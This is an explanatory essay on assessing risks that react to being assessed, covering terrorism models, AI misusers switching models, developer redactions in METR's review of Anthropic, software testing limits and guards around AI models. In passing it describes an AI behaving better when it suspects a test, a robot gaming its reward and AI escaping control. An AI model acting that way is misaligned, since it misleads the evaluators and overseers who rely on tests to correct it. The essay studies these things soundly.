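Dividing a risk into testable steps works best when the steps stay the same while people study them. Mapping an earthquake hazard doesn't change how the fault behaves, but somebody planning an attack may read a risk assessment, or just look at where the guards are standing, and pick a different target. Analysts in the United States had to deal with this difference after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a new government department became responsible for terrorism as well as floods and hurricanes.

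### Why the multiplication fails for terrorism

The government formed the Department of Homeland Security by merging 22 federal agencies. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recount that Congress urged it to work with the national laboratories. The laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, the method from nuclear engineering. The department's version was

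risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

In this formula, threat is the probability that somebody attempts a particular attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. For the brick apartment block, the corresponding numbers are the rate of strong shaking, the chance of collapse and the deaths in a collapse. The National Research Council suggests that the formula may first have been used to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century.

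In 2010, at the request of Congress, the National Research Council reviewed six of the Department of Homeland Security's risk models and processes. It judged the models for natural hazards to be near the state of the art, because they used extensive data and analysts had compared their results with real events. It found none of the department's other risk analysis adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested whether it was valid or reliable. The council did not demand precision, noting that even in a mature assessment an estimate can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. But analysts of natural hazards can usually say how uncertain their estimates are.

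Terrorism analysts had few past attacks to learn from and faced an intelligent adversary, meaning a person or group that wants to cause harm and chooses how after looking at the defences. The council sees little difference in principle between working out what a bomb does to a building and what shaking does to it. The threat term is the difficult one, because attackers prefer targets where they are likely to succeed and would do a lot of damage, so it depends on the other two terms. Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* makes the same point with a saying from earthquake engineering, that an earthquake exposes the weakest link in a building. An earthquake does not seek out the weakest building in the region, whereas a terrorist might.

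In an invented example, a city has two railway stations, East and West. Each year, the probability of an attempted attack is 0.08 at East and 0.02 at West. Half of all attempts succeed, and a successful attack kills 100 people. The city then puts barriers around East that cut the chance of success there to one in ten.

| Situation | Expected deaths a year at East | At West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
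| Before the barriers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After, if attackers behave as before | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| After, if most attackers switch to West | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| After, if most attackers at East give up | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

An analyst who keeps the old threat figures would estimate that the barriers save 3.2 lives a year. If the attackers come to prefer West as strongly as they had preferred East, the barriers save only 0.8. If the barriers instead deter most of the attackers at East, they save 3.8. The National Research Council warns that ignoring the switch to other targets overstates what a defence achieves, and that ignoring deterrence understates it.

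The multiplication in each row is correct, but it is a mistake to keep using the first row's threat figure once the barriers have changed the situation. The council accepts that analysts could, in principle, estimate probabilities that allow for such connections and then multiply them. But it says a simple product can't represent how a choice about one factor feeds back into the others.

### People who move on to the flood plain

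People react to defences against natural hazards too. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages building on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood gets through. If a levee reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, but the number of houses behind it grows from 100 to 400, the expected number of flooded houses stays at two a year.

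Assuming that the number of houses would stay the same would therefore be as wrong as assuming that the attackers would keep going to East. But the river has not responded to the levee, so the estimate of how often the water rises still holds. The householders also aren't trying to get flooded, and their reaction is much easier to forecast than an attacker's because they move slowly and apply for building permits.

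### Two attack plans

Brown and Cox give an example in which the standard method goes wrong even though every probability is correct and the attacker never sees the assessment. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A and B, perhaps against two port cities. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people.

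The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack on either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and the defences reduce the deaths but not his chance of success, so they don't affect his choice.

The standard method predicts that he will choose B, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. It therefore assigns B a probability of 1 and A a probability of 0, and recommends spending the whole budget on defending B.

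Now suppose that the attacker can find out whether B will work before he commits himself, for example by testing the port's inspections, but cannot do the same for A. There is a 60% chance that he will learn that B works, in which case he attacks B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that he will learn that it doesn't. He then tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

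- defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000;
- splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives. The defender's figures of 0.3 and 0.6 were right, but the attacker will know more on the day of the attack than the defender knows when spending the budget, and he will act on that knowledge.

Brown and Cox also describe a case in which the standard method gives the right answer because the attacker's research can't change his choice of target. After doing the research, he will put the chance of success at either 0.8 or 0.4 for an attack on B, and at either 0.25 or 0.35 for an attack on A. Even the lower estimate for B is above the higher estimate for A, so he always attacks B. Defending only B then saves 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 480,000.

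In another variation, the attacker can find out for certain whether each plan will work. He attacks A if it will work, attacks B if only B will work, and otherwise does not attack. The table gives the expected deaths in all three cases.

| What the attacker can learn | Chance that he attacks A | Chance that he attacks B | Deaths if only B is defended | Deaths if the defence is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
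| Nothing that changes his choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox say the defender's risk is lowest in the last case, because the attacker may discover that neither plan is worth trying. That seems wrong if risk means expected deaths. The attacks he abandons would have failed anyway, and his chance of killing people is still 0.72 (0.3 + 0.42), the same as when he can research only B. With the best available defence, expected deaths are 144,000, compared with 60,000 when he learns nothing useful.

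Brown and Cox's practical advice still holds after this correction. A defender who can't tell which row applies can split the budget, because that defence has the less bad worst case. Splitting it leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker turns out to be poorly informed, but 198,000 fewer if he is very well informed. They recommend this kind of hedging, which mathematicians call robust optimisation, over relying on a single best guess.

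### When attackers can see the assessment

An attacker who reads the assessment has more ways to make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, so he carries out the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening, whichever ones they ranked highest.

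Another attacker might doubt his own judgement and try whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed. Their ranking then comes true, but a random ranking would have too.

Both attackers follow unrealistically simple rules. Governments try to keep such rankings secret, but the results are hard to hide because anybody can see which stations have barriers.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the attackers know that some of them are elite and others are ordinary, but the defender doesn't. Type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11% of the time. The defender can strengthen the defences against only one type, and A seems the obvious choice.

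| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both groups, but it looks harder in the totals because elite attackers have mostly used type A and ordinary attackers have mostly used type B. If better defences against type A pushed everybody to type B, a defender relying on the totals would expect about 11% of attacks to succeed. The figures for each group imply that about 49% would succeed, up from 29% now.

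Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it can also occur in data on natural hazards. Old houses might appear to survive earthquakes better than new ones if most of the old houses stood on firmer ground. An engineer who misread those data would give bad advice about houses, but strengthening the new ones would not make earthquakes move to the firmer ground.

### The case for giving attackers probabilities

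Brown and Cox were replying to a 2010 article in which Ezell and colleagues defended the standard method. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that "there is no fundamental difference in this type of conditioning" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. A seismologist who gives an earthquake a 1% chance is describing the limits of her knowledge, since the fault will either slip or not. On this view, an intelligence analyst who gives an attack a 1% chance is doing the same thing. Ezell added in a later letter that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account.

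This argument is stronger against the two-plan example than Brown and Cox allow. The analyst only needs to know that the attacker can find out whether B works, not what he will discover. The analyst can then give A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6, and multiplying in the ordinary way favours splitting the defence. The analyst doesn't even need to be sure that the attacker can do the research. If q is the probability that he can, splitting the defence saves an expected 480,000 + 96,000q lives, while defending only B saves 540,000 whether or not he can. Splitting is better whenever q is above 0.625.

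Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack. For example, an analyst who has never suspected that there are both elite and ordinary attackers has no reason to separate them. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts' forecasts of what other countries, combatants and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses.

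Ezell had pointed to a US military system for predicting crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which found that a crude model could come close to that target, largely by predicting that conditions in the last period would continue. Such a model scores well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next. But it misses all the new conflicts, which a warning system is meant to predict.

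Ezell seems to be right that probability theory allows analysts to assign a probability to an attacker's choice. But the best decision changes at q = 0.625, and the analyst may have no evidence about whether q is 0.5 or 0.8. Brown and Cox want analysts to model an attacker's choices by working out what he could learn and how he would respond, instead of asking experts for a single probability.

Woo, who worked for the catastrophe-modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, is more hopeful about numbers. He points out that insurers don't need to know when the next attack will come, just as they don't need to know when the next earthquake will. They need a yearly rate of losses. In one simple model, terrorists succeed only while security is relaxed, and every major attack leads to a period of strict security that gradually lapses. If U is the yearly rate of successful attacks under relaxed security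 and V is the yearly rate at which strict security lapses, then the long-run rate of attacks is

UV / (U + V).

Suppose that an attack comes two years, on average, after security is relaxed, and that strict security then lasts two years. U and V are both 0.5, and attacks happen every four years on average. If the government keeps security strict for six years instead, they happen every eight years on average. The model includes both the attackers' patience and the government's response.

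Woo also derives a formula in which the probability of attack falls steadily from the most attractive cities and building types to the least. He compares it to the Gutenberg–Richter law because it has so few parameters. Seismologists found that law in earthquake records, but Woo derives his formula from assumptions about al-Qaeda's methods and relies on experts where data are sparse.

### Game theory and its limits

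Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, suits this problem. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) uses it to compare the best ways to defend a group of sites against chance and against a strategic opponent. The defender should concentrate money where it reduces damage the most when the threat is chance, but spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an opponent.

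For example, suppose a disaster would do €100 million of damage in the town of North and €80 million in the town of South. Every €1 million spent on protection reduces the damage by €1 million in North and by €2 million in South. The government has €35 million to spend, and either a storm or an attacker will hit one town.

| How the government spends €35 million | Average damage if a storm is equally likely to hit either town | Damage if an attacker picks the worse-hit town |
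|---|---|---|
| All on South | €55 million | €100 million |
| €30 million on North, €5 million on South | €70 million | €70 million |
| In proportion to the possible damage | About €65 million | About €81 million |

Spending everything on South is best against the storm because protection is cheaper there, but it achieves nothing against the attacker, who goes to North. Golany and colleagues find that the common practice followed in the last row is not the best policy in either situation.

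The table also shows that preparing for a clever attacker when the real danger is a storm adds €15 million to the average damage. An attacker who chooses carelessly, or who can reach only one of the towns, might resemble the storm more than the clever attacker in the model.

The National Research Council likewise warned that the assumptions in such models are open to question and that nobody had yet developed full game-theoretic methods for realistically complex problems. Armed forces have more than 60 years of experience with these models, but mostly against states, whose armies write down and rehearse their tactics. A terrorist plan may exist only in a few people's heads. The council still recommended that the department explore game theory and other alternatives to fixed probabilities, though it reported that some experts would keep the traditional method for attacks that can happen in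 only a few ways.

### Putting attacks and accidents on one chart

The National Research Council advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk, because it thought such a measure would probably be inaccurate or misleading. It preferred to present the risks side by side, each with its own measures and uncertainties. The council was more optimistic about a single analysis of ways to reduce risk, because one investment in resilience might help against both. An emergency generator, for example, keeps a hospital running whether a storm or a bomb has cut the power.

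The UK's National Risk Register puts malicious and non-malicious risks on one chart, but officials estimate their likelihoods differently. In the 2023 edition, they assessed the likelihood of non-malicious risks, such as floods, over a five-year period, using data, modelling and expert advice. For malicious risks they used a two-year period, and weighed what attackers intend to do against what they are capable of and how vulnerable their targets are.

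Counting the target's vulnerability as part of the likelihood makes sense, because attackers consider it when they choose targets. So does using a shorter period for attacks when attackers' plans can change quickly. But the difference in periods makes the chart harder to read, because a flood and an attack that each have a 1% chance of happening in any one year would have likelihoods of about 5% and 2%.

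### Misusers who change models

At least three parties can react to an assessment of AI: the people who misuse it, the companies that develop it and the models themselves.

Misusers who meet a safeguard in one model can try another model. The filter against bank fraud in the earlier example cost €100,000 a year and prevented 100 frauds, saving the victims €300,000. That calculation assumed that a fraudster whom the filter stopped would give up. Some might move to a weaker model without a filter instead. The number of frauds that the filter really prevents is then

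100 × (1 − share who move × their success rate compared with before).

If 60% move and succeed half as often, the filter prevents 70 frauds and saves €210,000. If 90% move and succeed 80% as often, it prevents 28 and saves €84,000, which is less than it costs. The banks would notice the difference, but the developer's records would look the same in both cases because they include only the requests that the filter blocked.

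How much protection a safeguard gives therefore depends on how difficult the harmful task is. A weak model can write a polite letter that pretends to be from a bank, so fraudsters lose little by switching to one. If a task is at the limit of what the strongest model can do, someone who switches to a weaker one may fail completely, and the safeguard works almost as well as the simple calculation suggests until weaker models catch up. An assessment of one company's model can't show how well the safeguard works or for how long, because both depend on what other companies have released.

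Some misusers will not switch. A teenager who asks a chatbot for something harmful out of curiosity may lose interest after a refusal. A fixed rate of attempts is a reasonable assumption for people like that, much as it is for the attacker whose research can't change his mind.

### Developers who choose what to show

When testers report that a model is dangerous, the developer may do what everybody wants and delay its release. The predicted harm then doesn't happen, and nobody can tell from the outcome whether the testers were right. A seismologist who warns of a high hazard may persuade people to strengthen their houses, but the earthquakes come at the same rate, so the estimate can still be checked against them.

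Developers also control most of the evidence. In 2026 Anthropic invited the independent evaluator METR to examine how fast the company was improving its Claude models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR analysed internal data from the company over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

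*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It also judged that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. An analyst extrapolating the pace of progress would therefore be dealing with a process that speeds itself up, which few natural hazards do.

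An analyst also can't base the forecast on the company's stated intentions alone. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the industry to slow improvements in AI's capabilities. An analyst who took that as a forecast would predict a slower pace, even though extending the recent trend gives a faster one.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where a redaction mattered.

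An earlier document shows how much wording can matter. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

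The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close the figure was. That omission matters because the company's policy included an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

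Selective publication can weaken even honest evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety test wrongly passes 30% of dangerous models. If a developer runs three independent tests of this kind, about 66% of dangerous models will pass at least one (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657). If the developer publishes only one pass, readers who don't know about the other tests will trust it far too much. An outside evaluator who sees all three results can prevent this, even if the details stay secret. METR was in a position to do much of that, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

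METR relied on records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. If it had, the models could also have reacted to the assessment. Models often write that they may be in a test, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to redact confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, publishing the full assessment would increase the risk it describes, which can't happen with a hazard map of faults. But the details are also valuable to the company. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy each reason explains.

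Showing the evidence to someone other than a competitor would solve part of the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions in exchange for it, but wants Congress to demand the full report. If legislators kept the report confidential, they could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing it to other developers.

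## How software fails

Much of the harm that AI does involves no attacker and no secretive developer. A hospital's scan-reading program can miss a tumour even though nobody tampered with the image and the developer published every test result. Safety engineers distinguish between parts that wear out and products that people designed wrongly. Software belongs in the second group, although accidents like this one resemble earthquakes or burst pipes in that nobody chose them.

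### Worn parts and design flaws

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as one that shuts down an overheating boiler. It classifies failures by cause. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, explain that engineers can give such failures a rate, which stays constant while ageing has little effect on the component. If one relay in 100 sticks each year, a factory with 300 relays can expect about three to stick next year.

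A systematic failure has a definite cause, usually in the design, and recurs until somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process or the instructions. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* gives the example of a circuit that needs a 5-volt capacitor but has a 3-volt one. Every unit of that product has the same weakness, and replacing the capacitor with another 3-volt one doesn't fix it.

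IEC 61508 classifies all software failures as systematic. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are present on the first day and remain until somebody changes the program. When safety systems were purely hardware, engineers mostly worried about random failures. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report on using AI in safety systems, their focus moved to systematic failures as these systems came to rely on software.

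Engineers still talk about a program's probability of failure, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains why this makes sense. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. Suppose a program misreads every scan of a patient who has a metal hip and is lying on the left side, as one patient in 5,000 does. A hospital that scans 5,000 people a year will see about one failure a year. A hip surgery clinic will see many more with the same program.

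The brick apartment block is similar in that the shaking varies while the building stays much the same. But a building fails when the shaking is too strong, whereas *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee. An engineer can expect a building that withstands strong shaking to withstand weaker shaking too, and can add a safety margin by designing for stronger shaking than is likely. A program that reads a thousand blurred scans correctly may still fail on a sharp one. Drawing a fragility curve for software would require some equivalent of the strength of shaking for the horizontal axis.

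Safety specialists disagree about whether to put numbers on design flaws. Ladkin (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to them. The standard instead rates, without numbers, how suitable a component is for a given safety task. Yet it also sets numerical targets for those tasks. The strictest, for systems that run continuously, is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Khlaaf, who objects to borrowing hardware techniques for AI, points out that measuring failures as if they were random wouldn't reveal the design flaws behind them. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the program needs to know the failure rate more than the cause of the failures.

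### How many tests it takes

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than p, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a program failing at rate p would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

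n ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The calculation that used 200,000 years of human survival to limit the rate of natural extinction has the same form.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

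A test for 1 in 10,000 that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

The trials also have to resemble real use, with rare kinds of patient appearing as often as they do in the hospital. Somebody then has to recognise the wrong answers. If a radiologist needs five minutes to check each scan, checking 30,000 trials takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

### Failures too rare to test for

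In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would fail on average once every ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

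Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at the required rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the risks would soon add up if the target for each were much laxer.

Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One is to remove bugs one by one, measure how quickly the program improves and extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the common bugs early, and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an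 error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The other approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately tend to get the same ones wrong. Butler and Finelli conclude that nobody can establish such low failure rates by statistical testing, whether there is one version or several.

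Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with a rule. If a tester knows nothing else about a program that has run for t hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of running for another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore very little evidence about the next billion. The reliability of the same company's earlier programs could justify more confidence at the start, but only if the company had a long record of similar projects.

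Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found this message still valid 18 years later. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but testers then had to worry more about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the answers was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because that depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case.

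Critical software can still be safe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its specification. The software-related accidents came from faulty requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Aircraft makers achieved this record mainly through slow and expensive code reviews, analysis and testing, all of which start from a precise statement of what the program should do.

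### Programs that learn from data

Developers train a scan-reading AI to recognise tumours by giving it labelled scans and running a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. ISO/IEC describe the training data as taking the place of a specification. An engineer can't check such a program against its requirements line by line, because nobody has written down how it should recognise a tumour, either as requirements or as code.

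Suppose a programmer meant to flag scans with shadows wider than 6 millimetres but typed 60. A colleague can find the line, correct it and confirm that no other part of the program uses that number. If a learned program misses tumours near the collarbone, no single number is responsible. The developer can add more scans of such tumours and train the program again, but this also changes numbers that affect its other results. ISO/IEC warn that data added to reduce one risk can undermine the measures against another, and that testers can't check each measure separately.

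The tester therefore has to start again with each version. At 1,000 trials a day, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes a month, so a developer who updates the model monthly would finish testing each version just as the next one replaced it. Written software has this problem too, since a correction can introduce a new fault, but its engineers can often show that a change affects only one part of the program.

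A chatbot's answer can also change with small differences in wording, such as an added question mark or a dropped capital letter. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even the same wording can get different answers. Suppose one in 200 ways of asking about a drug dose leads to a dangerous answer. A tester who tries 100 wordings at random has about a 61% chance of missing the problem. By the formula above, the tester would need about 600 wordings for this one question about one drug to have a 95% chance of finding it.

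In a 2024 report, ISO and IEC sort AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety methods apply. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known at the time. Deep learning models, the kind behind current chatbots and scan readers, mostly belong in Classes II and III. Statistical testing is one of the additional methods, but its results hold only while the inputs in use resemble those in the test, so a hospital that buys a new scanner may have to repeat the tests.

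### A thousand copies of one flaw

An earthquake shakes all the buildings on a street at once, so they don't fail independently. But the buildings differ in age, materials and the ground beneath them, so some usually stay standing when others collapse. Copies of a program have no such differences, so whatever makes one copy fail will make the others fail too.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a scan-reading program that has a 1% chance of breaking down in any month. Emergency teams of radiologists can cover 20 hospitals at a time. In one case, the hospitals use unrelated programs that fail independently. In the other, they all use copies of one program with a flaw that an event such as a certain date or a faulty update triggers everywhere.

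| | Independent failures | One shared flaw and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a month | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a month with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more failures than the teams can cover | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Average number of hospitals a month without cover | About 0.003 | 9.8 |

The average number of failures is the same, but the teams can handle nearly all of the independent failures and almost none of the shared ones. A month without failures is also much weaker evidence of reliability when the copies share a trigger. It counts as one trial and rules out only monthly failure rates above 95%, whereas with independent failures it would count as 1,000 trials and rule out rates above about 0.3%.

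Copies of a model that share a flaw don't always fail together. If the trigger is a rare kind of scan, each hospital using the model will encounter it at a different time, so the failures will be spread out much like independent ones. The first hospital to notice can then warn the rest. But an attacker who discovers the trigger can use it on all of them. Using different models is only a partial defence because, as ISO/IEC note, inputs crafted to cause errors in one model often cause errors in others with a different design.

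An update can introduce a shared trigger for failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world within hours. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the incident as a reason to assess how a company delivers an AI service as well as what the model can do. They also warn that minor risks may become intolerable at vast scale. A chatbot that answers one question in a million harmfully will give about 1,000 harmful answers a day if people ask it a billion questions daily.

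Shared design also makes flaws faster to fix. A developer can replace a flawed model in 1,000 hospitals overnight, while bracing 1,000 apartment blocks against earthquakes takes years.

### Guards around a model

Current tests of learned models include random trials and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say these tests provide "very low confidence". They argue that a developer can't make a critical system just by trying harder with everyday methods, because its failure rate has to be orders of magnitude lower. They recommend surrounding the model with other components that limit what it can do.

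A guard is a simple component that checks the model's output or the state of the equipment. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without modelling every detail of the core. Similarly, an AI system might choose the dose for an insulin pump while a short, conventional program blocks any dose above the limit the doctor set. Engineers can specify and test the short program thoroughly even if nobody understands the model.

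A guard can also make testing much easier. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous dose one time in 1,000 and the guard misses one dangerous dose in 1,000. If those failures are independent, a dangerous dose gets through one time in a million. Testing each part to the one-in-1,000 standard takes about 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in all, while testing the combination directly would take three million. But if the guard is another AI model trained on similar data, it may miss the same doses that the first model gets wrong, and the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a second, separately developed model to make a system more reliable, but say it is very hard to show by how much.

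Guards work best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard can check whether a dose is above the limit, but no simple measurement shows whether a polite letter to a pensioner is part of a fraud. ISO/IEC add that overly simple limits can restrict a model so much that there is little point in using it.

Engineers also need to know what the guard has to withstand. For a nuclear plant, they can specify the largest earthquake or tsunami they consider credible and design for it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could easily draw up an adequate list of such events for AI, since the same model may serve a bank, a school and a chemical plant.

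### Two opposite mistakes

Developers can often make a failure in an AI system rarer, but they can show only that it no longer happens in the cases they tried, whereas people used to ordinary software often expect a permanent fix. Suppose a hospital's program misses 40 tumours a year near the collarbone and 100 elsewhere. After retraining, it misses 10 near the collarbone and 120 elsewhere. The developer can truthfully say that it has cut misses near the collarbone by three quarters, but the total has fallen only from 140 to 130. The hospital needs new results for every kind of scan, including those the program used to read well.

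The opposite mistake is to treat AI as a force of nature that nobody can change. The essay *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* starts by describing AI models as unreliable software products that nobody can review or patch. It then moves towards treating AI as a natural force, comparing an AI system that has escaped control to the Chernobyl disaster and describing a runaway nuclear reaction as "a blind natural reaction".

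But people designed the reactor at Chernobyl, and after the accident engineers modified the other reactors of its type, which nobody can do to a geological fault. The essay's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has learned to collect as much dirt as possible, so it knocks over potted plants to vacuum up the soil. The essay accepts that retraining the robot among potted plants would solve this problem, though it might leave others. The maker could also reward the robot for clean floors rather than for collecting dirt, keep it out of rooms with plants, or not sell it.

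The harm from trusting patches too much, or from treating the failure rate as fixed, depends on how bad a single failure would be. If a program misreads scans at a known and modest rate, a hospital that trusts patches too much can discover its error by counting misread scans, and one that treats the rate as fixed mainly loses a chance to improve it. If one failure could kill thousands of people, a patch would come too late, and no feasible test can show beforehand that the failure is rare enough. People who see AI as a force of nature might prepare for that failure but could miss the surer precaution of limiting what the model can access.

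## Whether people control AI, and what their intentions settle

Limiting what a model can access is something people decide to do, and nobody can do it to a geological fault. Several writers think it is a mistake to compare AI with a natural hazard at all, because people control AI. They seldom write out the whole argument, but it seems to go like this:

1. AI systems are programs that people build and run.
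2. People who build and run something can change it or stop it.
3. So any harm that AI does traces back to human choices.
4. So the thing to assess is human conduct.

An assessor who accepted this would study companies, criminals and governments, and would have little use for methods that seismologists developed for faults.

### Who makes the argument

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, gives the fullest version of this argument. It was answering Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had compared AI to a meteorite heading for the Earth. Tegmark had also compared people who worry less than he does to the characters in the film *Don't Look Up* who refuse to look at an approaching comet. The group replies that he misunderstands human agency. It argues that only living things can value anything, so people have to give a machine its goals. It adds that the machine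 depends on people for its energy, parts and code, and has an off switch. In the group's view, a machine could act against its program only if it became alive, meaning that it could preserve and reproduce itself without human help. The group thinks we are no closer to that than we were in 1950.

This reply works poorly against the film. Its characters have months to deflect the comet, and they call off the attempt partly because a businessman wants to mine it. So someone can compare AI to that comet and still believe the outcome depends on what people do.

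In 2023 Yann LeCun expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, but he told the BBC that it would still run in a data centre "with an off switch", as Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports. He also said that people just don't build what they realize is unsafe. That safeguard depends on people recognising the danger before they build the system, whereas they can use an off switch after it has started to misbehave.

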